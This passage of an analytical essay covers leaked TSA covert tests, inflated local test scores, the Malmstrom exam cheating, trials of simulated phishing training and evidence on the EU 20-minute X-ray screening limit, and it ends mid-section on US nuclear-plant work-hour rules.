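Senior managers at Jackson suggested that screeners from Hattiesburg or Meridian, who had come to Jackson for remedial training, might have talked about the tests. Middle managers said that anything they had told staff was meant as training. DHS OIG found neither explanation credible, though it could not establish where the information had come from. TSA had already looked into the allegations in 2006 and found them "without merit", according to Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007). In AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007), a TSA spokesman accepted the Inspector General's findings but said the information came from Jackson screeners who had seen the testers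 while on temporary duty at the smaller airports and told their colleagues. He also said that TSA no longer tested neighbouring airports at about the same time, which was a sensible change whichever explanation was true.

It is hard to say how common such warnings were. The Inspector General's office also interviewed screeners who had undergone covert tests at five other airports, and almost all said they had not known about the tests beforehand. TSA headquarters knew of only a few improper disclosures since 2002. The Inspector General's office concluded that the problem was not systematic, but both kinds of evidence depend on people reporting something that would discredit them or their employer. The leaks at San Francisco and Jackson came to light only because screeners complained.

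Even a vague warning can spoil a test. An officer whose supervisor tells her to be careful this morning may reject bags on weaker suspicion and so catch more threats than she would on an ordinary day, but she may return to her usual standard by the following week. A warning that describes the testers is worse, because she can pass the test by examining only their bags.

### The message of 28 April 2006

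In the spring of 2006, DHS OIG began covert tests of access controls at 14 airports, starting with Charleston, Savannah and Jacksonville. On 28 April, while the testers were still in Jacksonville, NetHub, the office that relays messages from TSA headquarters to the airports, sent about 388 TSA employees an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test". According to the email, government testers with fake identity cards and altered boarding passes had been to Charleston and Jacksonville and were trying to place bombs on aircraft. It also described a couple and how the woman differed from the photograph on her card.

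DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) traces the email's text to airline security representatives. TSA's head of security operations had not approved the email and took steps to recall it within 14 minutes. It still reached at least 187 people, four of whom worked at airports that the testers had yet to visit. Several senior TSA officials, including the agency's liaison to the testers, knew about the email, but none of them told DHS OIG, which had 11 airports left to test.

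TSA defended the message by saying it had feared real impostors. The NetHub official who handled the message said he thought it described possible unauthorised tests by people outside the government. In *Oral Testimony of Administrator Kip Hawley on Covert Testing*, Hawley (2007), the head of TSA, told a congressional committee that the sender had known nothing of the Inspector General's tests, and that there was "no tip off and no cheating". The agency also argued that others had already spread the word, and that the tests concerned airports and not TSA's own operations.

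DHS OIG replied that the email named government agencies as the testers, and that TSA would have alerted the FBI, the air marshals or its own intelligence staff if it had believed that impostors were trying to plant bombs on aircraft. TSA alerted none of them, and it recalled the email without telling the recipients why. The Inspector General concluded that TSA was at a minimum complicit in the leak.

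DHS OIG was investigating a leak of its own tests, so it was hardly neutral. Its report also does not show that the email changed the result of any later test. The NetHub official may have made an honest mistake, but that would not excuse the silence afterwards, when a phone call would have let the testers change their methods or send different people.

### Missing data and flattering results

Hawley also told the committee that TSA ran more than 70,000 electronic tests on its workforce every day, presumably meaning TIP images. Within a few years, some of this testing had stopped. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA moved to new X-ray machines at certain airports between fiscal years 2009 and 2012, but switched TIP off on them for an extended period because the software had compatibility problems. Many older machines could not send their results to headquarters automatically,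 and some airports did not send them by hand. In fiscal 2013, nearly 14% of airports (about 60 of some 440) reported no TIP data. A year later, the larger airports were all reporting again, but the gaps at the smallest had generally grown.

A missing report does not prove that TIP was off. Some airports had the results and used them locally, and a few had no commercial flights for part of the year. But TSA could not say how many airports fell into each group, and it had no procedure for noticing when one stopped reporting. A programme of test threats can lapse unnoticed, because screeners who see no test images cannot get the low scores that would send them to remedial training.

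The covert tests continued, but their results overstated how well screeners performed. Since 2007, local TSA staff had run the tests under the Aviation Screening Assessment Program, using role players who carried prohibited items through the checkpoints. In recent years they had run about 6,500 tests annually. In fiscal 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. At most of them the contractor's results differed from the local testers', and TSA officials told GAO that screeners had performed worse in the contractor's tests. The size of the difference is classified.

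TSA's explanation was that local testers had trouble keeping the tests secret. It had already suspected this because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find role players the screeners would not recognise. One of the smaller airports used new employees and people from the National Guard, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration.

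TSA extended the contractor's work by six months, and its officials said the gap then narrowed. They credited more frequent communication with airport directors about the contractor's findings. Local tests may have become more realistic, which was the aim. But the gap would also have narrowed if screeners had improved in the contractor's tests or learned to recognise its testers. Without the detection rates, outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

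### The Inspector General's tests of 2015 and 2017

In June 2015, press reports said that testers from the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) had got prohibited items past TSA in 67 of 70 attempts. The official results are classified as secret, but Inspector General Roth publicly called them "troubling and disappointing" in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), his testimony to a Senate committee.

The testers hid disabled handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies to test both the screeners and the body scanners' software, which marks suspicious spots on a generic outline of a person. A tester could get through because the software marked nothing, or because an officer failed to find the item at the marked spot. Roth attributes the weaknesses in TSA's screening to both technology and human error. The reported failure rate of 96% therefore covers both kinds of failure and doesn't show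 how often officers alone miss an item. It also can't be compared directly with the results of the local tests, which measured how well officers followed existing procedures. DHS OIG tested the checkpoints again in 2017 and reported weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures, but the detailed results are again classified.

TSA responded to the 2015 tests with an eight-hour course for all its screeners and a list of 22 major corrective actions. Roth thought this response was far better than those to earlier tests, although 21 of the 22 actions were still open in June 2016. By then the checkpoints were under heavy pressure. TSA had asked for 1,441 fewer screeners in its fiscal 2015 budget and 1,666 fewer in the next, because it expected quicker checks of supposedly low-risk passengers to save labour. After the Inspector General's audits, it gave up some of those quicker checks.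 It now had fewer screeners and more passengers, and long queues formed in the summer of 2016. Staff at eight of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was sometimes hard to find enough people both to run the checkpoints and to complete the required training.

### The redesign of 2016

TSA redesigned its covert tests in 2016. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two separate programmes, one much better protected against leaks than the other.

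TSA's Inspection office, which tests the whole screening system, began to choose airports at random from different regions and size groups. It barred testers from returning to an airport within a set period, because screeners had been likely to recognise repeat visitors. Teams told the airport's director about a test only just before it started. They tested several checkpoints at once and then left, since news of a test spreads quickly between checkpoints. Headquarters staff built all the test items and hid them in the same way each time. The office also recruited statisticians and set rules in advance for excluding results, so that nobody could discard inconvenient failures later.

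In one scenario, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags could get through. This sample is large enough for a useful national estimate. If screeners caught half of the devices, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 6 percentage points either way, or somewhat more if results within the same airport tend to be similar.

The Security Operations office, which tests how well screeners follow procedures, had local staff run most of its tests. To check their results, it sent headquarters teams to repeat some of the same scenarios, and it expected the two detection rates to be close. GAO compared the rates using about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. For checked baggage, the rates were close enough to meet TSA's own standard. For items carried through checkpoints, on the body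 or in a bag, the tests run by local staff showed a higher detection rate in all three half-years, by more than the standard allowed. TSA officials said the gap was generally shrinking.

The auditors found some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams bought some of their own materials and built their own test items, so the difficulty of the tests varied. Screeners passed all three local tests that the auditors watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters teams. Three local tests are too few to measure the gap.

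TSA had reported the local rates, the higher of the two, to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every quarter as a performance measure. In October 2018 it told OMB that it was reviewing the measure and expected to have new measures by fiscal 2020.

From fiscal 2018, TSA also included the size of the gap in the annual performance reviews of airport directors, so directors whose local tests were too easy would do worse. But TSA's comparison used only the first four local tests of a scenario at each airport, which is too few to judge a single airport reliably. Screeners who catch 60% of items will catch all four about 13% of the time, and those who catch 80% will do so about 41% of the time. A director could also take special care over those four tests and run the rest as before, though GAO does not report that anyone did.

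GAO also faulted the choice of scenarios. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 described 20 possible attacks through the lanes for pre-approved passengers, who get lighter screening. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal 2017 used such a lane. The office chose scenarios mainly on its staff's judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong.

Even a well-run test achieves little if nobody fixes what it finds. Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process that TSA set up in 2015 to deal with them. By September 2018, one had been closed, two years after submission, because the office responsible had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three had waited months for TSA to decide which office should handle them. TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, including setting deadlines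 for this process and improving the secrecy of local tests.

The tests did lead to at least one practical change. Several kinds of covert test showed that screeners had difficulty interpreting crowded X-ray images. In response, TSA tried requiring passengers in 2016 to take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, which gave screeners a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedure nationwide.

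### How scores drift upwards

San Francisco's managers and contractor set out to help screeners pass, but scores can drift upwards without any such plan. Suppose a local coordinator always uses the same bag and a tester the screeners know. The screeners pass, nobody needs retraining and headquarters has no questions. A coordinator who uses strangers and hides the items well will record more failures, have to explain them, and lose screeners from the line during retraining. Both may be equally honest, but only the second has a reason to change how they test, so over the years the habits that produce good scores are the ones that last.

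The US Air Force had a related problem at Malmstrom, a base in Montana whose officers stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. In January 2014 it disclosed that officers there had shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams, some of them by text message. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but the Air Force's investigation found that commanders had heavily emphasised perfect scores. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said many officers saw the scores as the main factor in promotions, and that the demand for perfection had created undue stress and fear. She thought officers had cheated to get 100%, not because they could not pass.

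In March 2014 the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom for failures of leadership, though none had taken part in the cheating, and the commander of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the monthly exams pass/fail. Unlike at San Francisco, where the people in charge helped those being tested to cheat, the people taking the test at Malmstrom did the cheating. But those in charge at both places stood to gain from high scores, so they had little reason to ask why the scores were so high.

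Under pass/fail marking, an officer gains nothing by turning a 95 into a 100, but an officer close to the pass mark still has a reason to cheat because an 89 is penalised. Airport screeners' tests were already pass/fail, and their scores drifted upwards anyway. TSA learned how far they had drifted only when it paid people from outside the airports to repeat the tests.

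## Simulated phishing: test threats sent to a whole workforce

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, giving away a password or opening a dangerous attachment. Filters stop most of them, and recipients have to judge the rest. Unlike airport screeners, who look for threats all day, the nurses, accountants and shop managers who receive these emails judge them only in passing.

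Many employers send imitation phishing emails to their own staff. Anyone who falls for one lands on a web page that reveals the test and explains how to spot such emails, a method known as embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US health department recommends monthly simulations to medium-sized and large healthcare organisations. The paper's study, at the hospital system UC San Diego Health, is one of the largest experiments on whether embedded training works.

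### Test emails and test bags

The hospital system sent each employee about one test a month. For someone who receives 1,000 emails a month, that is one test in 1,000 emails, whereas screeners at the airport in Buser's study saw a test threat in one of every 34 bags. Matching that rate would take about 30 tests a month.

Screeners also learn the result of every test immediately, whereas embedded training gives feedback only to people who click. In the median simulation at UC San Diego Health, 10% of staff clicked. The other 90% got no feedback that month, even if they had recognised the test.

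Employers usually choose the test emails from a vendor's library and have to set their filters to let them through. UC San Diego Health got this setting wrong for one group of staff in each of two months, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's tests. So staff may be practising on messages that the filter would normally catch, while the real attacks that get past it are harder to recognise.

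The consequences of failing a simulation vary by employer. UC San Diego Health told its staff that the results would not affect their employment. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, published an anecdote about an analyst at a large investment bank who could lose his job for failing three simulations in a year.

### Rare attacks in the inbox

Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018) tested whether the prevalence effect occurs in email. The volunteers, 33 students according to Geeks.fyi's *Phishing psychology*, each handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. At the 1% rate, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The experiment was small, and each participant in the 1% condition saw only three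 attacks.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". The more attacks a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the ones that remain. Monthly tests can do little to change this. Hakim (2020) cites an estimate that one email in 392, or about 0.26%, is a phishing attempt, and the share that reaches an inbox is presumably smaller. For someone who receives 1,000 emails a month, a monthly test adds 0.1 percentage points, so real and simulated attacks together are still much rarer than in the experiment's 1% condition.

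### Click rates depend on the lure

At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation message first and the Outlook message later could report a 94% fall in its click rate even if employees had learned nothing. A security team that has to show progress therefore has a reason to send the more effective lure first, much as local testers at US airports had a reason to make their tests easy.

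The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to make such results comparable. It rates an email on the number of cues that could give it away and on premise alignment, meaning how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. Jacobs and Sharp (2023) list spelling mistakes, a spoofed domain and an outdated logo among their examples of cues. An email with few cues and a good fit is hard to recognise as phishing.

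In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Members of the firm's IT security staff rated 19 test emails, and each employee received one. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The scale therefore predicts average click rates, but it barely distinguishes easy emails from medium ones.

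In *Phish Out of Water*, another NIST study, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 phishing cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. About 7% clicked and 17% reported the email. Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue doesn't affect whether people click. A control group that receives the same lures is a safer way to judge whether training works than any rating of the lures' difficulty.

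### Three trials of training

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 randomly selected employees. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a test, for instance by entering a password, and the other half did not.

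The half with the training page clicked more often (3,593 times against 3,087) and more often took dangerous actions such as entering passwords (2,730 times against 2,155). Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since the groups were random and large. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have created a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence.

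Ho and colleagues randomly divided 19,789 hospital staff into five groups and followed them through eight monthly campaigns in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. The other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with content that was either generic or adapted to the email they had fallen for. Averaged over the ten lures, the click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups. Many people in the trained groups had not yet clicked on anything and so had seen no training, although by the eighth month 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The training may therefore have had a larger effect on those who saw it, but an employer that adopts embedded training gets the average effect.

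The financial technology firm trained employees before the test rather than after they clicked. About half of the employees watched video lectures and took a quiz, and most of the others did the same plus interactive exercises. The untrained control group had only 462 people because the firm needed nearly everyone to complete the annual training for compliance.

| Trial | Employees | Test emails each | Click rate without training | Click rate with training |
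|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 8 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | up to 8 | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Rozema and Davis conclude that training does not work, but their control group is too small to show this. The 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so their result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one at the hospital. They also report that, relative to the control group, training did 9 to 10 points better on hard lures than on easy ones. They call the overall interaction non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. I would not rely much on this difference, because perhaps 170 people in the control group received a hard lure, and the same vendor made both the training and the test emails.

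### Why the pages teach so little

At UC San Diego Health, more than half of visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had seen one without finishing it. There was no such difference for static pages, which Ho and colleagues take as evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped. But finishing the exercise required answering every question, so the people who finished may simply have been more conscientious.

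Reminding people that phishing exists may matter more than what the training page teaches. Ho and colleagues describe *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by the Swiss-based team behind the 15-month experiment. In the follow-up, employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a training page. People who had clicked on one test had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After correcting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance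 of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The data cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because nobody clicked without seeing a page.

By the higher estimate, the increase was about 11 points when the next email used the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or authority, and about 4 points when it shared none of them. If the page had taught people to recognise those tactics, the increase should have been smaller when the tactics were repeated, though a lasting weakness for one tactic in some people could explain the pattern. The increase almost disappeared after pages that combined an appeal to emotion or gut feeling with a prompt to report suspicious mail. There were only 17 campaigns, so other differences between them could explain this.

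A much simpler measure, a short warning above the test emails, did better in the 15-month experiment. Employees who saw the warning clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for an equally large group without warnings. But the company put warnings only on test emails, never on harmless messages, so the result provides little evidence about habituation.

### Measurement and awareness

Defenders of simulations say these trials are too narrow a test. Sophos, a security company, reports the objection that the hospital study measured only click rates. Hoxhunt blames badly designed programmes. Simulations might still be worthwhile if they measured an organisation's weaknesses, kept staff alert or led people to report attacks sooner.

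Click rates can measure a whole workforce precisely if the lures are comparable, but they are a poor measure of individuals. An employee who ignores all eight tests could still, at 95% confidence, have a true click rate of up to 31%. Hundreds of hospital staff avoided seven tests and then failed the eighth. If these staff and their colleagues had all been equally likely to click on a given lure, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once, not far above the actual 56%. Clicking was not confined to a careless few, so an employer that punishes people for a handful of failures is punishing them partly for bad luck.

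A click rate also counts people who never opened the email as having passed. In the university campaigns that tracked opening, staff opened only 35% of the test emails. Such tracking misses some readers, but many of the people who passed had probably never read the test email.

The trials cannot show whether simulations keep staff alert, because the control groups at the hospital and at Lain's partner company also received test emails. The trials measured the effect of adding the training page to those emails. To measure the effect of the emails themselves, researchers would have to send none to one group for months, then give everyone the same final test.

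### Reporting as a collective check

The best argument for involving employees is that one person's report can protect many others. Lain's partner company added a button for reporting suspicious email, and participants used it on 9.4% of the tests. If 100 people received a real attack and each independently had that chance of reporting it, at least one report would be almost certain. An attack aimed at a single person would have only a 9.4% chance of being reported.

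Reports also came quickly, with about 10% arriving within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, and that at least one would very likely arrive within five minutes. If each report has a one-in-ten chance of being that fast, the probability of at least one such report is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months. In the last five months, employees reported 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

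Reporting speed matters because people also click quickly. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 55% of campaigns among staff who had watched the lectures, 36% among those who had also done the exercises and 43% in the control group. There were only 33 campaigns in all, so the differences could be due to chance. A report that comes after the first click can still protect later readers if security staff remove the email from other inboxes.

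None of this shows that simulations make people report more. At the financial technology firm, 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of untrained staff reported the test, a difference that could also be due to chance. At Lain's partner company, another 6,300 employees who had the button but were not in the experiment reported about 0.65 emails each, while participants reported about 0.23 each, not counting the tests. The two groups may have had different jobs or received different amounts of suspicious mail, but the figures are no evidence that eight test emails made people more likely to report real ones.

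Confirming to employees that an email they reported was malicious may encourage them to report more. Those who received confirmation later reported more than those who did not, but the comparison was not fully random. It counted people who had reported only harmless mail as unconfirmed, even if they were in the group due to receive confirmation.

### When checking is a side task

No study directly compares test threats at airports with those in offices, and TIP has never been tested in a randomised trial like those in which embedded training did so poorly, so the evidence doesn't show that test threats work at airports and fail in offices. It does show that the two settings differ in how well they can measure individual performance. A screener at Buser's airport saw hundreds of test threats in half a year, enough for a rough individual score, while a hospital employee received about six test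 emails.

The other differences could plausibly weaken the effect on vigilance, but this is inference. Most employees get no feedback on most tests, and those who do can close the page and return to work, whereas a screener has to deal with the message before the next bag. Searching for threats is also the screener's job, while an employee who studies every email falls behind with other work. The type of work did matter at Lain's partner company, where staff who mostly used a single specialised program, such as shop workers, fell for the most tests. They reported 7.6% of the tests they received, compared with 22% for office workers.

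A reporting button sends doubtful emails to people whose job includes judging them and who see far more real threats. Of the 7,191 real emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the rest, about 18%, were malicious. An automatic system settled most of the reports. IT staff decided the remaining 689 and overturned the system's verdict in 50 of them. The company could test how carefully staff check these reports by mixing in known phishing emails that the system had wrongly cleared.

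## The 20-minute limit on X-ray screening, and limits on working hours

In the EU, airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stay off that task for at least 10 minutes, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). During that time they can rest or do other work at the checkpoint, such as helping passengers prepare their trays or searching bags by hand. The same limit applies to screening hold baggage and cargo. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but not this limit.

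The wording leaves room for exceptions. The Commission did not define "normally", and the limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a lull in traffic suspends it. The rule also does not restrict how many images a screener may review in 20 minutes.

Some airports have moved their screeners to quieter rooms away from the checkpoint. These airports would like longer sessions, because screeners who change position every 20 minutes lose time walking back and forth.

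### The decline of attention over time

In psychology, vigilance means staying alert to rare signals over a long period. In experiments going back to Mackworth's in 1948, people watch a monotonous display for a simple, rare signal. Their performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes. They catch fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, which suggests a loss of sensitivity. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes two main explanations. Monotony may let attention drift, or sustained attention may use up a limited mental resource. The second explanation has more support.

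Buser thinks the 20-minute limit probably comes from this research. Her evidence is only a conversation with an airport security expert in 2019, but the numbers match, and the Commission had little other evidence to use because hardly anyone had measured how professional screeners' performance changes from minute to minute.

A signal on a monitor may pass in a moment, so a brief distraction can cause an observer to miss it, whereas a screener has to give an answer on every bag. Some prohibited items, such as liquids, also turn up often, so screeners wait less time between finds. But a threat in a crowded suitcase is much harder to recognise than the signals in most vigilance experiments. Nobody could tell in advance whether the decline would be larger or smaller at the checkpoint than in those experiments.

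### An hour at the screen

In an experiment that Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger published in 2020, 71 professional screeners searched simulated cabin bags for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the EU rule requires, and the other worked without a break. Everyone did the test twice, three to five weeks apart. In one session, one image in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other, half did.

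Sensitivity did not decline during the hour. It rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up until then. The group without breaks performed as well as the group with them. Chavaillaz and colleagues had also found no difference between break schedules in a baggage-search experiment with students.

The screeners' readiness to reject a bag did change after the first 20 minutes. It fell when threats were rarer and rose when they were common, then stayed roughly level. Tiredness would not easily explain shifts in opposite directions. The screeners had been told how common threats would be, but they seem to have adjusted only once they had seen enough bags to get a sense of the rate themselves.

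Working without breaks was more stressful. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Zurich research organisation that ran the study with Oslo Airport, gives average stress scores of 1.7 without breaks and 1.4 with them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both averages are low, but the scores varied more among those who had no breaks. CASRA points out that a screener who can work for an hour once may not manage it several times a day for months.

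The experiment also lacked the pressure of a queue, because a slow screener held nobody up. The software moved on to a new set of images every fiveminutes, however far the screener had got, and the researchers counted only the first 24 images of each set, which everyone had time to finish.

A small decline could also have gone unnoticed. If the counted images contained the usual share of threats, each screener saw about 12 threats per 20 minutes in the session with rarer threats, and the whole sample saw about 850. At a hit rate of 80%, a simple margin of error for the change from one 20-minute period to the next would be nearly 4 percentage points. The session with common threats gives a more precise estimate, but it is less like airport screening.

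### Four months of real bags

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly divided 50 screeners into two groups, both working in a remote room next to the checkpoint. One group followed the 20-minute rule. The other group could screen for up to 60 minutes, stopping earlier if they felt tired. The analysis covers the 41 people who completed at least eight sessions, 22 of them in the long-session group.

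Those 22 worked for 34.7 minutes at a time on average. Their 1,170 sessions included about 250,000 images, over 6,000 of them with a test threat inserted by the airport's TIP software. The share of test threats they caught fell over the course of a session only when the task load was high, meaning that they were getting through many images per minute. At low or average load, which accounted for 85% of the images, it held steady. (The thesis prints the statistical coefficient for this interaction with a plus sign, which would imply the opposite. Its text and abstract agree with each other, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

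Meuter and Lacherez had found something similar in 2016, using TIP records from another study of an international airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by 2 percentage points over a session, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds. A fall from 90% to 88%, for example, means 12 misses in every 100 threats instead of 10.

Meuter and Lacherez got the figure of 5.4 by dividing their sessions into a busier half and a quieter half, so it isn't a natural limit. Buser's screeners averaged a little over six images a minute, judging by the totals, and showed no decline at that pace. The pace at which performance starts to decline probably depends on the bags, the machines and the screeners.

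The field results are also biased towards good performance. Because screeners could stop when they were tired, the results for the fiftieth minute come only from people who still felt able to work. A fixed 60-minute session would also keep tired screeners working. Buser notes that her conclusions may not apply to airports with fixed sessions.

Whether screeners caught a test threat depended more on the individual than on time on task. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in detection, while time on task, task load, their interaction, the date and the time of day together accounted for 1.8%. Screeners also differed in how long they wanted to work. On average, the 15 who answered a questionnaire thought about 32 minutes ideal and found it hard to continue after 39. Because screeners could end the longer sessions, they had no reason to find them unbearable, and the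 long-session group reported no more distress than the group that followed the 20-minute limit.

Buser concludes that regulators could consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes, preferably by letting each screener decide when to stop after the first 20. Her evidence supports a longer limit in quiet and average periods but counts against it in busy ones, although nobody has tested whether a break after 20 minutes would prevent the decline at a fast pace.

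### Seeing less or stopping fewer bags

Rubinstein (2020) proposed that screeners under strain can still recognise threats but save effort by becoming less willing to stop a bag. His dynamic-allocation resource theory predicts that hits, false alarms and response times fall together, whereas in the classic vigilance decline false alarms and response times rise.

Suppose a rested screener catches 84% of threats and rejects 16% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ (the usual measure of sensitivity) of 2. An hour later she catches only 80%. If she now rejects 20% of harmless bags, her sensitivity has fallen to a d′ of 1.7. If she rejects 12%, her d′ is still 2, and only her threshold for rejecting a bag has changed. Her hit rate falls by the same amount in both cases.

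Ghylin and colleagues found the second pattern in a 2007 laboratory study. Hits, false alarms and response times fell between the first and fourth hours of a baggage-search task, but a measure of sensitivity did not. Buser's field results also partly fit Rubinstein's theory. Over a session, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, and at high load they also missed more test threats.

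But neither airport study could measure false alarms, a common limitation of TIP records, and Buser accepts that she cannot be sure a changed threshold explains her results. Screeners who stopped searching sooner would produce much the same record, because they would decide faster and notice fewer suspicious objects, both dangerous and harmless.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If fatigue has reduced a screener's sensitivity, she needs rest. If she has raised her threshold for stopping a bag because each stop takes effort and delays the queue, a 10-minute break may change little. She will do better with more time per image or enough colleagues to search the bags she rejects.

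Buser describes the faster decisions and fewer bag searches as greater efficiency. That is fair when the hit rate holds steady, because passengers get through sooner without weakening security. But a supervisor would see the same two trends if screeners had begun to rubber-stamp.

### A cap on minutes does not cap pace

In a 20-minute session, a screener who views five images a minute sees 100, while one who views ten a minute sees 200 and has six seconds for each. Both comply with the EU rule, but the airport evidence suggests that the faster screener is more likely to miss threats as the session goes on. An airport could instead limit images per minute, or allow 40-minute sessions in quiet periods and require shorter ones at peak times.

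Limiting pace requires enough staff, and the arithmetic is simple. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the review of AI output, writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose that 600 items arrive each hour and that each needs 30 seconds. They require 18,000 seconds of work, or five hours, so the organisation needs five reviewers. If only three are on duty, they have 10,800 seconds between them, which leaves 18 seconds per item.

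The organisation can restore the 30 seconds in three ways:

- **More staff.** It can put two more reviewers on duty. Under the EU rule it would need more than that, because a screener who takes 10 minutes off after every 20 spends only 40 minutes of each hour at the screen. Keeping five screens occupied takes seven and a half people, so in practice eight, though they can do other checkpoint work in between.
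- **Fewer items.** Three reviewers can properly examine 360 items an hour, so something else has to deal with the other 240. The EU regulation allows software to clear some X-ray images without a screener looking at them. This saves time, but any threat the software clears will never reach a person.
- **Slower flow.** The three reviewers can take 30 seconds over each item and let the queue grow by 240 an hour. After a two-hour peak, 480 items would be waiting, and clearing them would take another 80 minutes even if nothing new arrived.

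Even five reviewers can keep up only if items arrive evenly and no review takes longer than 30 seconds. Bags and alerts come in bursts, so a manager needs some spare capacity to avoid both queues and rushed reviews.

If the manager does none of these things, the reviewers will probably examine each item less, so no queue will build up to prompt complaints. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents. Those patents are less likely to be valid, so the examiners' errors under time pressure lean towards approval.

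Naito also shows why hiring may be only a temporary solution when the number of items keeps growing. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito presents this calculation as theory, with assumed growth rates. Passenger numbers do not usually grow that fast, so it is more relevant to reviewers of material that software can generate with little effort.

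### Work-hour limits at US nuclear plants

The EU rule concerns tiredness that builds up within an hour. Other rules limit shifts and working weeks, and those at US nuclear power plants show what can happen to such limits when staff run short. Part 26 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations limits the working hours of plant operators and security staff, among others. The security jobs listed in NRC guidance include armed officers and alarm station operators. The alarm station operators' task resembles a baggage screener's, because they watch for intruders at sites where nearly every alarm is harmless.

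The limits were a response to heavy overtime. The NRC had issued guidelines on working hours in 1982, but plant managers could authorise staff to exceed them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, plants increased security, and many security officers complained to the NRC about excessive overtime over long periods. In April 2003 the NRC ordered plants to limit these officers' hours. In 2008 it added limits for security officers and other key staff to Part 26.

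The current rules are in eCFR's *Work hours*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. They relax one of the limits when a plant faces an increased threat:

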